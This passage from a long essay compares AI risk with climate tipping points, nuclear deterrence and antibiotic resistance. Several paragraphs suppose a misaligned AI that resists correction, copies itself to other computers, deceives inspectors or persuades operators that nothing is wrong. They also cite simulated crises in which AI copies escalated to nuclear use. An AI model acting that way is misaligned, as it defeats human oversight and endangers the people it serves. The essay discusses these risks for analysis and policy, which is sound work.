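| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C | 1.4–8°C | 50 years (15–300) |
| Arctic winter sea ice | 6.3°C | 4.5–8.7°C | 20 years (10–100) |

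These ranges are wide. The range for the Atlantic circulation runs from roughly today's temperature to far above any warming that current policies would cause. Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies*, part of a large 2025 assessment, does not rule out that the circulation has already passed its threshold. Estimates have also changed since the first assessment of this kind, in 2008, which put the West Antarctic threshold at 3.5 to 5.5°C. In one model, Greenland's ice sheet had no threshold for total collapse, although part of the ice did not grow back once enough had melted.

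The 2025 assessment projects large-scale damage to the Amazon at only 1.5 to 2°C. This is compatible with the 2022 range, which leaves out deforestation and the damage it adds to that from warming.

Warm-water corals are the clearest case so far. *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* (McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta, 2025) puts the corals' threshold at 1.2°C of warming, with a range of 1 to 1.5°C. Between 2023 and 2025, more than 80% of the world's reefs had enough heat to cause bleaching, in which stressed corals expel the algae that feed them. Even if warming stopped at 1.5°C, reefs would have a more than 99% chance of tipping. The world had already passed 1.2°C when the previous assessment came out in 2023, but its contributors didn't announce a breach because they weren't sure how soon 1.5°C would follow. The world can thus pass a threshold some years before scientists are confident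 that it has.

One shift can also set off another. For instance, meltwater from Greenland weakens the Atlantic circulation. But Bdolach and colleagues found that large chain reactions became less likely once their model included each shift's effect on global temperature, mainly because a collapse of the ocean currents would cool the planet.

### What people can and cannot undo

Extinct species do not return if temperatures fall. In September, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published a report on what happens if warming passes 1.5°C and later comes back down. In Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*, a speaker named Roberts warns that returning to 1.5°C "doesn't mean we return to the same world we left".

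Melted ice sheets can grow back in principle, but only if people bring the temperature well below the threshold that caused the loss. According to Armstrong McKay and colleagues, the Greenland ice sheet can probably survive up to about 1.5°C of warming, but once melted it would return to full size only below about 0.3 to 0.5°C. The equation overstates the cooling needed. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020) ties c to warming so that c reaches 0.385 at the threshold temperature. Taken literally, the equation would then allow Greenland's ice to return only in a world 1.5°C colder than before industrialisation. Either way, regrowth would take thousands of years, so the loss is irreversible in practice.

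Ice sheets are also slow to begin collapsing. *Climate tipping points could lock in unstoppable changes to the planet* (Naturpress, 2022), by a contributor to the 2022 assessment, explains that collapse starts only if warming stays above the threshold for several decades. A short overshoot might therefore do no lasting harm.

Unlike ice sheets, Arctic summer sea ice has no known threshold. It has shrunk roughly in proportion to the carbon dioxide that people have emitted, so it should recover if temperatures fall. People can also remove carbon dioxide from the air, though this is slow and expensive, and a railway company can pay to rebuild a line after a flood. All of these changes do serious damage, but only lost species and collapsed ice sheets would remain after governments had solved the original problem.

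### How governments have done

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Each country writes its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. Every year the UN Environment Programme calculates the emissions gap, the difference between the emissions those pledges would produce and the level that would meet the goal.

According to the latest figures, from October, the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as the year before (Carbon Brief, *UNEP*, 2026). UNEP now considers warming above 1.5°C inevitable. In the best case still possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require countries to cut emissions by 45% by 2035, but their pledges add up to cuts of 11–15%.

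The best case also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, roughly eight years of current emissions. UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), describes the ability to do this as uncertain. The goal has slipped even though there is an agreed way to measure the gap. The summary puts the gap in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes, but it would have been 25 billion against the pathway UNEP used a year earlier, which assumed cuts from 2020 onwards that never happened.

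Temperature projections have improved since the Paris Agreement. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* reports that in 2015 scientists thought the world could warm by as much as 5°C. UNEP's projection for current policies was 3.1°C in 2024 and 2.8°C in 2025. The 5°C figure was an upper limit, so comparing it with UNEP's projections overstates the improvement. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) also attributes 0.1°C of the fall between 2024 and 2025 to changes in method. The 2026 projection is still 2.8°C, or 2.6°C if countries keep all their pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

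A separate analysis, Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies. It concludes that progress has stalled for five years, with good and bad policies cancelling each other out, but it also finds signs that global emissions may be about to peak. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

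### Why the ozone treaty worked

Governments have dealt much better with ozone depletion, another global atmospheric problem. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, a far greater loss than any model had predicted.

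Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon tightened this to a complete phase-out. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the substances the treaty covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

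Ozone depletion was an easier problem than climate change in several ways. A small number of companies made CFCs, and they could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost. Rich countries expected to gain from acting even if others did not, because they would avoid many cases of skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol was also well designed. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, gave poorer countries money and ten extra years to switch, and let members tighten the limits as the science improved. Cheating was hard to hide. In 2018 researchers noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

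Fossil fuels, by contrast, cause over 70% of greenhouse gas emissions and still supply most of the world's energy, so every industry has some reason to resist limits on them. Like CFCs, the most advanced AI models are made by a few companies, which depend on a few chipmakers. But demand for AI looks more like demand for oil, because nobody is offering hospitals, armies and software firms a harmless substitute that does the same work.

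The ozone layer also recovers once the chlorine is gone. Negotiators could begin with a weak treaty and strengthen it over several years because the extra damage caused by the delay was not permanent. The same approach would be dangerous for an ice sheet close to its threshold, where the damage from a delay could be permanent.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulating disasters

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh compares the smaller harms from AI to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which looks minor. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many such harms gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, the familiar story in which a superintelligence with the wrong goals suddenly overwhelms humanity.

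First, many separate AI systems cause local damage by spreading false information, helping criminals break into computers, and putting people out of work. The damage then spreads through the institutions each system affects. Next, the harms make each other worse, as when people who no longer trust the news also stop trusting the government that is trying to fix the economy. Society becomes less able to correct itself, until something causes it to collapse.

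Her illustration is set in 2040. A cyberattack using AI shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse, and years of disinformation turn the hardship into riots. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks fail because conditions have become so unusual. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars, which might be irreversible in themselves.

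The equation shows why the same event could be harmless at one time and disastrous at another. A shock of 0.45 fades when c = 0 but tips the system when c = 0.3. Kasirzadeh's accumulated harms correspond to c, and the cyberattack to the shock.

But fragility explains only why a shock does so much damage, not why people could not rebuild afterwards. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and answers that today's world is far more connected, as the spread and disruption of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic supports her claim about how far a crisis can spread, but lends little support to her claim about permanence, since most economies recovered within a few years. For the collapse to last, there would have to be a second stable state, in which something prevents society from recovering after the shock has passed. Permanent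 surveillance by a government that nobody can remove might be one, but she doesn't develop the idea.

Her catastrophe also differs from loss of control. In the 2040 scenario no AI needs goals of its own, and people might still be able to switch off every system involved. That would not restore the power grid or anyone's trust in the news. In a loss of control the power may stay on and the economy may even grow, but nobody can correct the systems running it. (Gradual disempowerment would be loss of control by accumulation.)

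Gradual AI progress could still lead to a sudden catastrophe. Capability could rise smoothly for years until some system becomes able to prevent its own correction, and the change after that could be quick. In the equation, a slow rise in c also ends in a quick change.

### Which changes from AI would last

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is as permanent as extinction because nobody can recall the copies. How much this permanence matters depends on the model. An old model that writes mediocre essays can circulate forever without much harm, and defenders will usually have newer models. The permanence would matter a great deal if a model could help someone build a weapon against which there is no good defence.

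Dependence is closer to hysteresis. Suppose a hospital has an AI system read its scans, and over fifteen years its radiologists retire and nobody trains new ones. If the system then turns out to be unsafe, the hospital can switch it off and return to its old software, but it will have no radiologists. It would first need to pay for years of training, and perhaps hire more doctors than it ever employed before. One hospital can manage this by borrowing radiologists from others. A whole country whose hospitals had all done the same would find it much harder to recover, though it still could with enough time and money, as long as somebody remembered how to teach the skill.

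Gradual AI risk might also have early warning signs. If slower recovery is a sign of an approaching threshold, regulators could record how long hospitals, banks and power companies take to return to normal after an AI system fails. Growing recovery times would be a reason to slow adoption, even if failures were becoming rarer.

A system that resists correction is the worst case, because people would have to defeat it before they could repair anything. It might copy itself to other computers or persuade its operators that nothing was wrong. Whether people could reverse the situation would then depend on whether they or the system were more capable, and waiting could make the situation worse.

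Institutions can stop most of the harm AI has caused so far by removing its cause, as they normally do with managed risks. If a company's hiring software rejects good candidates, the company can withdraw it, and a court can order compensation. If an investment in data centres is unwise, the investors lose money. Such failures can still ruin individual lives.

### Thresholds without physics, and a hazard that fights back

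Climate scientists can define the threshold they are trying to estimate as the level of warming beyond which the loss of an ice sheet becomes irreversible. They can measure warming to within a fraction of a degree, and they understand why ice melts faster at lower altitude. They can also study past warming, such as the long natural warm period when Greenland's ice probably collapsed and the world was more than 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation. Their estimates of the threshold are still uncertain by several degrees, but more research can narrow the range.

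Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI. Kasirzadeh treats setting critical thresholds as outside the scope of her paper and says only what such work would have to consider. No society has previously handed its work to machines that can reason. If capable systems behave differently from weak ones, as Harms suggested, evidence from today's models could also be misleading. This is currently a large difference between AI and climate change, though research might reduce it.

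The second difference, that a misaligned AI might work against attempts to correct it, is probably more important. Feedbacks can make warming worse, but the climate does not change its behavior to deceive inspectors or get around emissions cuts. A misaligned AI might do both, and then more monitoring of the usual kind would not help much.

Efforts to limit climate change already face opponents who plan. Companies that sell fossil fuels lobby against them, and Climate Action Tracker criticises the United States, Canada and New Zealand for reversing their climate policies. But these opponents are human, subject to laws and elections, and they suffer from the heat like everyone else.

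Irreversibility by itself does not set AI apart, because climate change also has irreversible thresholds. Past a tipping point, the usual method of cutting emissions no longer restores what was lost, so tipping points differ in kind from other problems in climate policy. In a Stockholm Resilience Centre article (2025), Manjana Milkoreit, a contributor to the 2025 assessment, similarly argues that tipping points need new forms of governance as well as reforms to existing institutions.

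The climate record also gives people less reason to be reassured by gradual AI progress. Warming is slow and well measured, independent experts broadly agree on its cause, and the physical hazard does not act strategically. Governments still missed the target, and UNEP has now published seventeen emissions gap reports. Governments fell short because cutting emissions costs money now, while most of the benefit comes later and much of it goes to other countries. A government deciding whether to slow down its own AI companies faces similar incentives. If it failed to do so, that would not show that AI is a new kind of problem, since these incentives have been enough to defeat climate policy even without a strategic adversary.

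## Nuclear deterrence

A nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union could have killed hundreds of millions of people within days, so neither government could learn to prevent one by trial and error. Their main method was deterrence, which means convincing a rival that an attack would do it more harm than good. Nuclear war is the hazard already managed by governments that comes closest to the problem Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which people have to get something right without first surviving a failure.

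### What stood in for trial and error

If one side could destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack, both would have a reason to strike first in a crisis. A secure second-strike force, one that can survive an attack and still retaliate, removes most of that reason. The United States and the Soviet Union both put missiles on submarines, which were very hard to find. Strategists called the result mutual assured destruction (MAD).

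The weapons also had to stay unused until a leader ordered otherwise. American launch crews worked in pairs, so that no one person could fire a missile, and many warheads had permissive action links, locks that open only with a code. (Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the air force set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros for years. The air force denies it.)

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a hotline the next year. Later treaties capped the number of long-range weapons, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against them, so that neither side could hope to escape retaliation.

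Officials could also rehearse nuclear crises in war games. In Proud Prophet, an American war game in 1983, limited nuclear strikes grew into all-out war, and the political scientist Paul Bracken credits the game with ending official interest in several plans for such strikes. But players know that nobody will die, so they may act differently in a real crisis. Rehearsals also carry risks. In November 1979, American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had run a training scenario on the live system.

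### Two near misses

On 27 October 1962, American destroyers near Cuba dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine, B-59, to make it surface. The Americans had sent Moscow a description of this signal, but the crew apparently never received it. The Americans also did not know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's batteries were nearly flat, parts of it were hotter than 45°C, and it had lost radio contact with Moscow. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain thought that war might have begun and ordered his crew to ready the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be travelling on B-59, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Other veterans doubt that the captain came so close to firing.

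The second incident began just after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported that an American missile was on its way, followed by four more. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people, and relations with the United States were very bad. Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a bunker south of Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm because he reasoned that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later found that the satellite system had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

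It is hard to say how close either incident came to war. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. But in both cases the outcome depended partly on who was on duty.

### Sagan and Waltz

The political scientists Scott Sagan and Kenneth Waltz drew opposite conclusions from this history in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Waltz thought that nuclear weapons make leaders careful because everyone can see what a nuclear war would do. He argued that a state doesn't need a large arsenal or perfect control over it, since even a small chance that a few warheads will survive and hit its rival's cities is enough to deter an attack. He thought the slow spread of nuclear weapons might even make the world safer. On this view, decades without nuclear war are unsurprising, and near misses don't lead to war because frightened people back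 down.

Sagan replied that large organisations handle the weapons, and that these organisations have routines, blind spots and members with careers to protect. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he tested Perrow's theory of normal accidents on the American nuclear forces, and found more close calls than he had expected. Some were caused by the safeguards themselves. For example, the air force kept a bomber circling near its radar station at Thule in Greenland so that the crew could report whether the Soviets had destroyed the station if it went silent. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed near the station with four hydrogen bombs. None produced a nuclear explosion. If one had, the station and the bomber would both have gone silent, which was the expected sign of a Soviet attack.

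Waltz and Sagan could each be right about a different danger, since Waltz's theory mostly concerns deliberate war and Sagan's concerns unintended war. Waltz better explains why no leader started a nuclear war deliberately, but his theory explains much less about how an accident, such as a bomber crashing in the wrong place, could lead to one.

### What 77 quiet years prove

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so two or more states have had nuclear weapons for 77 years without a nuclear war. If the risk of war is the same every year, p, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest annual risk compatible with the record at the usual 95% confidence level, which is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 77 years, it gives 3/77, or about 3.9% a year.

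| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 3.9% | 5% | 98% |
| 10% | 0.03% | over 99.9% |

The record of peace so far doesn't exclude an annual risk of 3.9%, which would make war within a century almost certain. It also does little to separate an annual risk of 0.1% from one of 1%, since such a record is only twice as likely under the lower figure. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 years of peace. A war that killed everyone would also leave nobody to record it, so survivors can only ever see records without one.

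Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, compares the years since 1945 to a run of coin tosses that all came up tails. He thinks near misses can supply some of the information missing from that record, much as precursors do for reactors. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) describes his calculation for a single type of crisis, one involving Cuba. He estimated that events that could start such a crisis occur at a rate of 6% a year, that a third of them lead to a major crisis, and that 10 to 50% of major crises lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying these gives a 0.2 to 1% chance a year that a crisis of this type leads to nuclear use. The 10 to 50% estimate matters most and has the least evidence behind it, because there are no failure rates for presidents like those reactor analysts have for pumps.

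Adding more incidents does not remove this difficulty. Seth Baum helped build a model of accidental nuclear war that used an estimate, reported by Vice, of 43 to 255 false alarms a year between 1977 and 1983. Its 90% range for the annual risk of such a war between the US and Russia still ran from 0.02% to 7%, and the upper end was higher than the bound based only on the years without nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* combined historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters to estimate an annual risk of 1.1% for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between those two countries. Such estimates are a reasonable basis for planning, but they narrow the range mainly by adding judgement.

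### Arms control in 2026

Several of the Cold War substitutes for trial and error are now in poor condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. In their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), Lewis and Stein mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked.

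Six months later, Moscow and Washington still had no agreement. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep the old limits temporarily, but Washington wanted a better deal that included China. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have started "yesterday", as DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

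On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and repeated the 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). The one hint of movement was that Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (2026) reported few tangible results from Trump's trip.

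Nuclear-armed submarines still patrol, so the threat of retaliation remains. But the two largest nuclear powers have lost their agreed limits and inspections while they still have the weapons. That is a poor precedent for expecting an AI treaty to last as long as the danger.

### Deterring a rival's AI project

Nuclear deterrence works on a few states that can identify one another, whose leaders want to survive, and whose weapons have no goals of their own. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) tried to apply the idea to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, so its rivals would sabotage the project rather than let it finish. If every state knows this, none should try to build it, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, then escalate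 to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. States would also keep their own projects vulnerable to attack, for instance by building data centres far from cities, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept both superpowers vulnerable to retaliation.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) assigns two countries 3 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but with these payoffs a country does at least as well by racing as by holding back, whatever its rival does. If the threat of sabotage reduced a lone racer's payoff by even one point, holding back would be the better response to a rival that held back. The threat would have less effect on two countries that were already racing.

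Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare the proposal with seven conditions that they think made nuclear deterrence work.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | a launch | missing |
| Visible attack | missiles show up on radar | missing |
| Known attacker | usually obvious | missing |
| Ability to retaliate survives | submarines | uncertain |
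| Retaliation works | almost certainly | uncertain |
| Owner keeps control of the weapon | very likely | uncertain |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | yes | not yet |

Other critics doubt that sabotage would achieve enough. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A delay may not deter a government that thinks success would bring control of the world. The essay also calls the plan for inspections circular, since a state needs to see a rival's project before it can credibly threaten it, but needs a credible threat to make the rival accept inspections. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025)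 adds that counting chips and data centres can miss better algorithms, as happened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong, cheap model. A government could lose everything if it misses a breakthrough, or start a war if it wrongly believes a rival has made one.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that their critics wrongly judge MAIM by the requirements of retaliation. MAIM relies on stopping a project early, so it needs neither surviving forces nor a known attacker. They also argue that a red line can be useful while it is still vague. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test where that threshold lies. Relying on pre-emption answers the objections about retaliation but strengthens the one about visibility,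 because it is harder to judge a research programme that a rival is trying to hide than to notice an explosion.

Their suggested red line is a large fleet of AIs doing AI research without people. Gradual progress makes that line harder to use, because AI takes over research a little at a time and no single step looks worth a war. But as Wildeford and Delaney note, gradual progress may also leave rivals only months apart, so that nobody gets the overwhelming lead that would justify sabotage. RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest making use of this in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the US to build up its ability to withstand a rival's AI-enabled attacks, whoever is ahead. Like the missile submarines, this would make it less important to move first.

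### Weapons with aims of their own

These proposals all deter governments, but none would deter a misaligned AI that had already escaped its owner, which is where the nuclear precedent fails most clearly. Yudkowsky and Soares give ten reasons why AI is harder to manage than nuclear weapons in *Won’t AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, a page on their book's website. Several concern differences in politics or scale that public alarm or regulation could change. For example, leaders know that a nuclear war could kill their own families, and no start-ups are trying to multiply the world's warheads by ten every year.

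The claim that engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be is mostly right, but their estimates can be far off. The Castle Bravo test in 1954 was two and a half times as powerful as its designers predicted, and its fallout poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

The more serious reasons to think AI risk differs in kind are that nuclear weapons do not make plans, copy themselves or become more intelligent than their owners. Permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, work because a warhead does not try to unlock itself. If an AI did try, adding more locks of the same type might not help, and that would be a difference in kind. It would also be unclear how to threaten such a system, since it might have many copies and no cities to protect. Credible threats do not necessarily make AI decision-makers cautious either. In the simulated crises of *AI Arms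 and Influence* (2026), two copies of Anthropic's Claude, the pairing whose threats were most credible, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. These were games with nothing at stake, so they are weak evidence about a real crisis.

Some nuclear safeguards could still help governments keep control of AI before it reaches that point. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, recall that the Americans shared permissive action links with the Soviets because each side was safer if the other's weapons were locked. They suggest sharing AI safety technology in the same way. They also favor the approach of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricts how warships behave around one another without limiting the ships themselves, and think similar rules could require countries to give notice of large training runs. Complicated safeguards would be harder to share. Hatz reports Jeffrey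 Ding's finding that sharing them requires close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing its secrets.

*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, argues that people have chosen the wrong nuclear comparison for AI, and that nuclear winter is a closer one. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. The article argues that AI disruption also spreads through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict, and cites disinformation, political polarisation and fake media as early examples. The comparison suits the accumulating harms Kasirzadeh describes better than it suits an AI takeover. But governments can prevent a nuclear winter by deterring the war that would cause it, whereas there is no attack to deter when thousands of companies adopt AI for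 ordinary commercial reasons.

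## Antibiotic resistance

Bacteria are the textbook case of an adaptive hazard. They regularly evolve resistance to drugs that chemists developed to kill them, even though they don't plan anything and threats of retaliation have no effect on them. Developers also produce AI systems through a kind of selection, so how far selection alone can go against a safeguard is relevant to AI risk.

### Resistance without a plan

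When a bacterium divides, it copies its DNA and occasionally makes a mistake. Most of these mutations are useless or harmful. Very rarely, one protects the cell from an antibiotic, for instance by altering the protein the drug attaches to. The mutation gives the cell no advantage until a patient takes the drug. Then the ordinary bacteria die, and the mutant's descendants take over the space and food they leave behind.

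Bacteria also pass genes to one another, often on plasmids, small loops of DNA separate from the main chromosome. A bacterium can therefore pick up a resistance gene that evolved years earlier in a different species, and a single plasmid can carry resistance to several drugs.

Resistant bacteria tend to grow more slowly than ordinary ones, because the mutation that protects them may also make a protein do its normal job less well. Ordinary bacteria can therefore crowd them out once the drug is gone, which is one reason for doctors to prescribe antibiotics sparingly. But further mutations can restore normal growth, and the resistance may then persist even without the drug.

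Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, filmed bacteria evolving resistance in a jelly-filled dish 120 centimetres long and 60 wide. The two ends contained no antibiotic, and the dose rose in bands towards the middle. When the antibiotic was trimethoprim, the bands held 3, 30, 300 and 3,000 times the dose that normally stops the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

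The bacteria spread across the drug-free jelly and stopped at the first band. Eventually a mutant appeared along the edge, and its descendants spread across the band until they reached the next one and stopped again. They covered the strongest band in 10 days. With a second drug, ciprofloxacin, the strongest band held 20,000 times the normal dose, and the bacteria covered it in 12 days.

The bacteria needed the intermediate bands to reach the highest dose. When the team put the drug-free jelly right next to the highest dose, the bacteria never got across. A band of moderate strength between the two let them through, though more slowly if that band was too strong. Selection can only build on mutants that already survive, so each step toward high resistance has to be useful in itself.

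The film also shows that selection does not always spread the most resistant mutants. Some of them arose behind the advancing edge, where their relatives blocked their way. When the researchers moved a few to the front, the mutants grew at doses that had stopped the bacteria there.

The dish is simpler than a hospital. *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli*, a later study that used a smaller version of the dish, notes that such experiments leave out gene transfer, which plays a major part in spreading resistance among patients.

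### Why two drugs work better than one

Suppose a patient with a very heavy infection carries a trillion (10¹²) bacteria, and one in 100 million (10⁸) resists any given drug. If the patient takes one drug, about 10,000 resistant bacteria will survive and multiply. If the patient takes two drugs at once, a bacterium has to resist both to survive. When the two kinds of resistance are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the expected number of bacteria resistant to both drugs is 0.0001, and only about one such patient in 10,000 would have any.

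| Treatment | Calculation | Expected cells resisting the whole treatment |
|---|---|---|
| One drug | 10¹² × 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 |
| Two drugs together, independent resistance | 10¹² × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001 |
| Two drugs together, with a mutation that defeats both in one cell in 10 billion | 10¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 100 |
| Two drugs, one after the other | 10¹² × 10⁻⁸, after regrowth | 10,000 |

The shared mutation in the third row defeats both drugs at once, as the flood disabled both generators in the reactor example. It is a hundred times rarer than resistance to either drug alone, but it raises the expected number of survivors a millionfold. Real bacteria can gain this kind of shared resistance. Some of the mutations Baym and colleagues found were in stress-response genes that help protect bacteria against many antibiotics and toxins, and a plasmid with several resistance genes has the same effect.

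In the last row, the 10,000 survivors of the first drug grow back to a trillion, which takes about 27 doublings. All of them now resist the first drug, so the second drug is effectively used alone. In the 1940s, many tuberculosis patients given only streptomycin improved and then relapsed with resistant bacteria. Adding a second drug made resistance much rarer, and the standard treatment became several drugs taken together for months. It still fails when patients have to stop early, or when one of the drugs no longer works, which makes resistance to the others more likely.

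The calculation also assumes that bacteria cannot look for a shared weakness. They find one only by chance, at a rate researchers can measure, so doctors can work out how many drugs they need.

### Deaths, targets and new drugs

The best estimates of the damage come from two studies in *The Lancet* by the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) project. The second, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimates that 4.71 million people died in 2021 with a resistant infection that contributed to their death, and that 1.14 million of them would have lived if the infection had responded to drugs. It projects that by 2050 these figures will rise to 8.22 million and 1.91 million a year.

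The larger figure barely moved between 1990 and 2019, but only because large changes cancelled out.

| What changed, 1990–2019 | Effect on yearly deaths with a resistant infection |
|---|---|
| More people | +1.74 million |
| Changing age structure | +0.79 million |
| Lower death rate from sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection | −3.09 million |
| Larger share of deadly infections resistant | +0.68 million |
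| Other factors | +0.05 million |
| Total | +0.16 million |

Vaccines, clean water and better sanitation probably explain much of the fall in sepsis. Deaths caused by resistance fell by 60% among children under five but rose by almost 90% among people over 70. Most of the projected increase in deaths comes from a larger and older population. At any given age, the average risk of dying from resistance should fall slightly by 2050.

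The World Health Organization's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025), which draws on more than 23 million confirmed infections, estimates that about one in six laboratory-confirmed infections was resistant in 2023. Europe has some of the best hospitals and data in the world, but its governments are missing their own targets. Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026) reports that the target for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium, was a 5% fall in resistant infections, but they rose by 72% between 2019 and 2025. But infections with resistant *Acinetobacter*, another hospital bacterium, have almost halved since their peak in the pandemic. *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance targets remain largely unmet 5 years before 2030* (Giske, Diaz Högberg and colleagues, 2026) also found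 some progress in reducing antibiotic use.

At the United Nations in September 2024, governments promised to cut deaths associated with resistance by 10% by 2030. The baseline is the 4.95 million deaths in 2019 estimated in the first GRAM study, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022). The second GRAM study forecasts that governments will miss the target without new measures. According to WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026), 173 countries have a resistance plan, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22% of countries say that theirs is both funded and fully in force.

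New drugs are scarce too. According to CIDRAP's *Reports identify weakness in global pipeline for new antibiotics, diagnostics*, WHO counted 90 antibacterial products in clinical development in 2025, down from 97 in 2023. Only 15 are innovative, and only five work against at least one of the bacteria that WHO considers most critical. MedPath's *WHO reports alarming decline in antibacterial pipeline as drug resistance crisis deepens* adds that there isn't enough data on 10 of the 15 to rule out cross-resistance, in which resistance to one drug also makes another less effective. Much of the problem is commercial. Doctors rightly keep a good new antibiotic in reserve, so its maker sells very little. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the next year.

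### How Israel contained an outbreak

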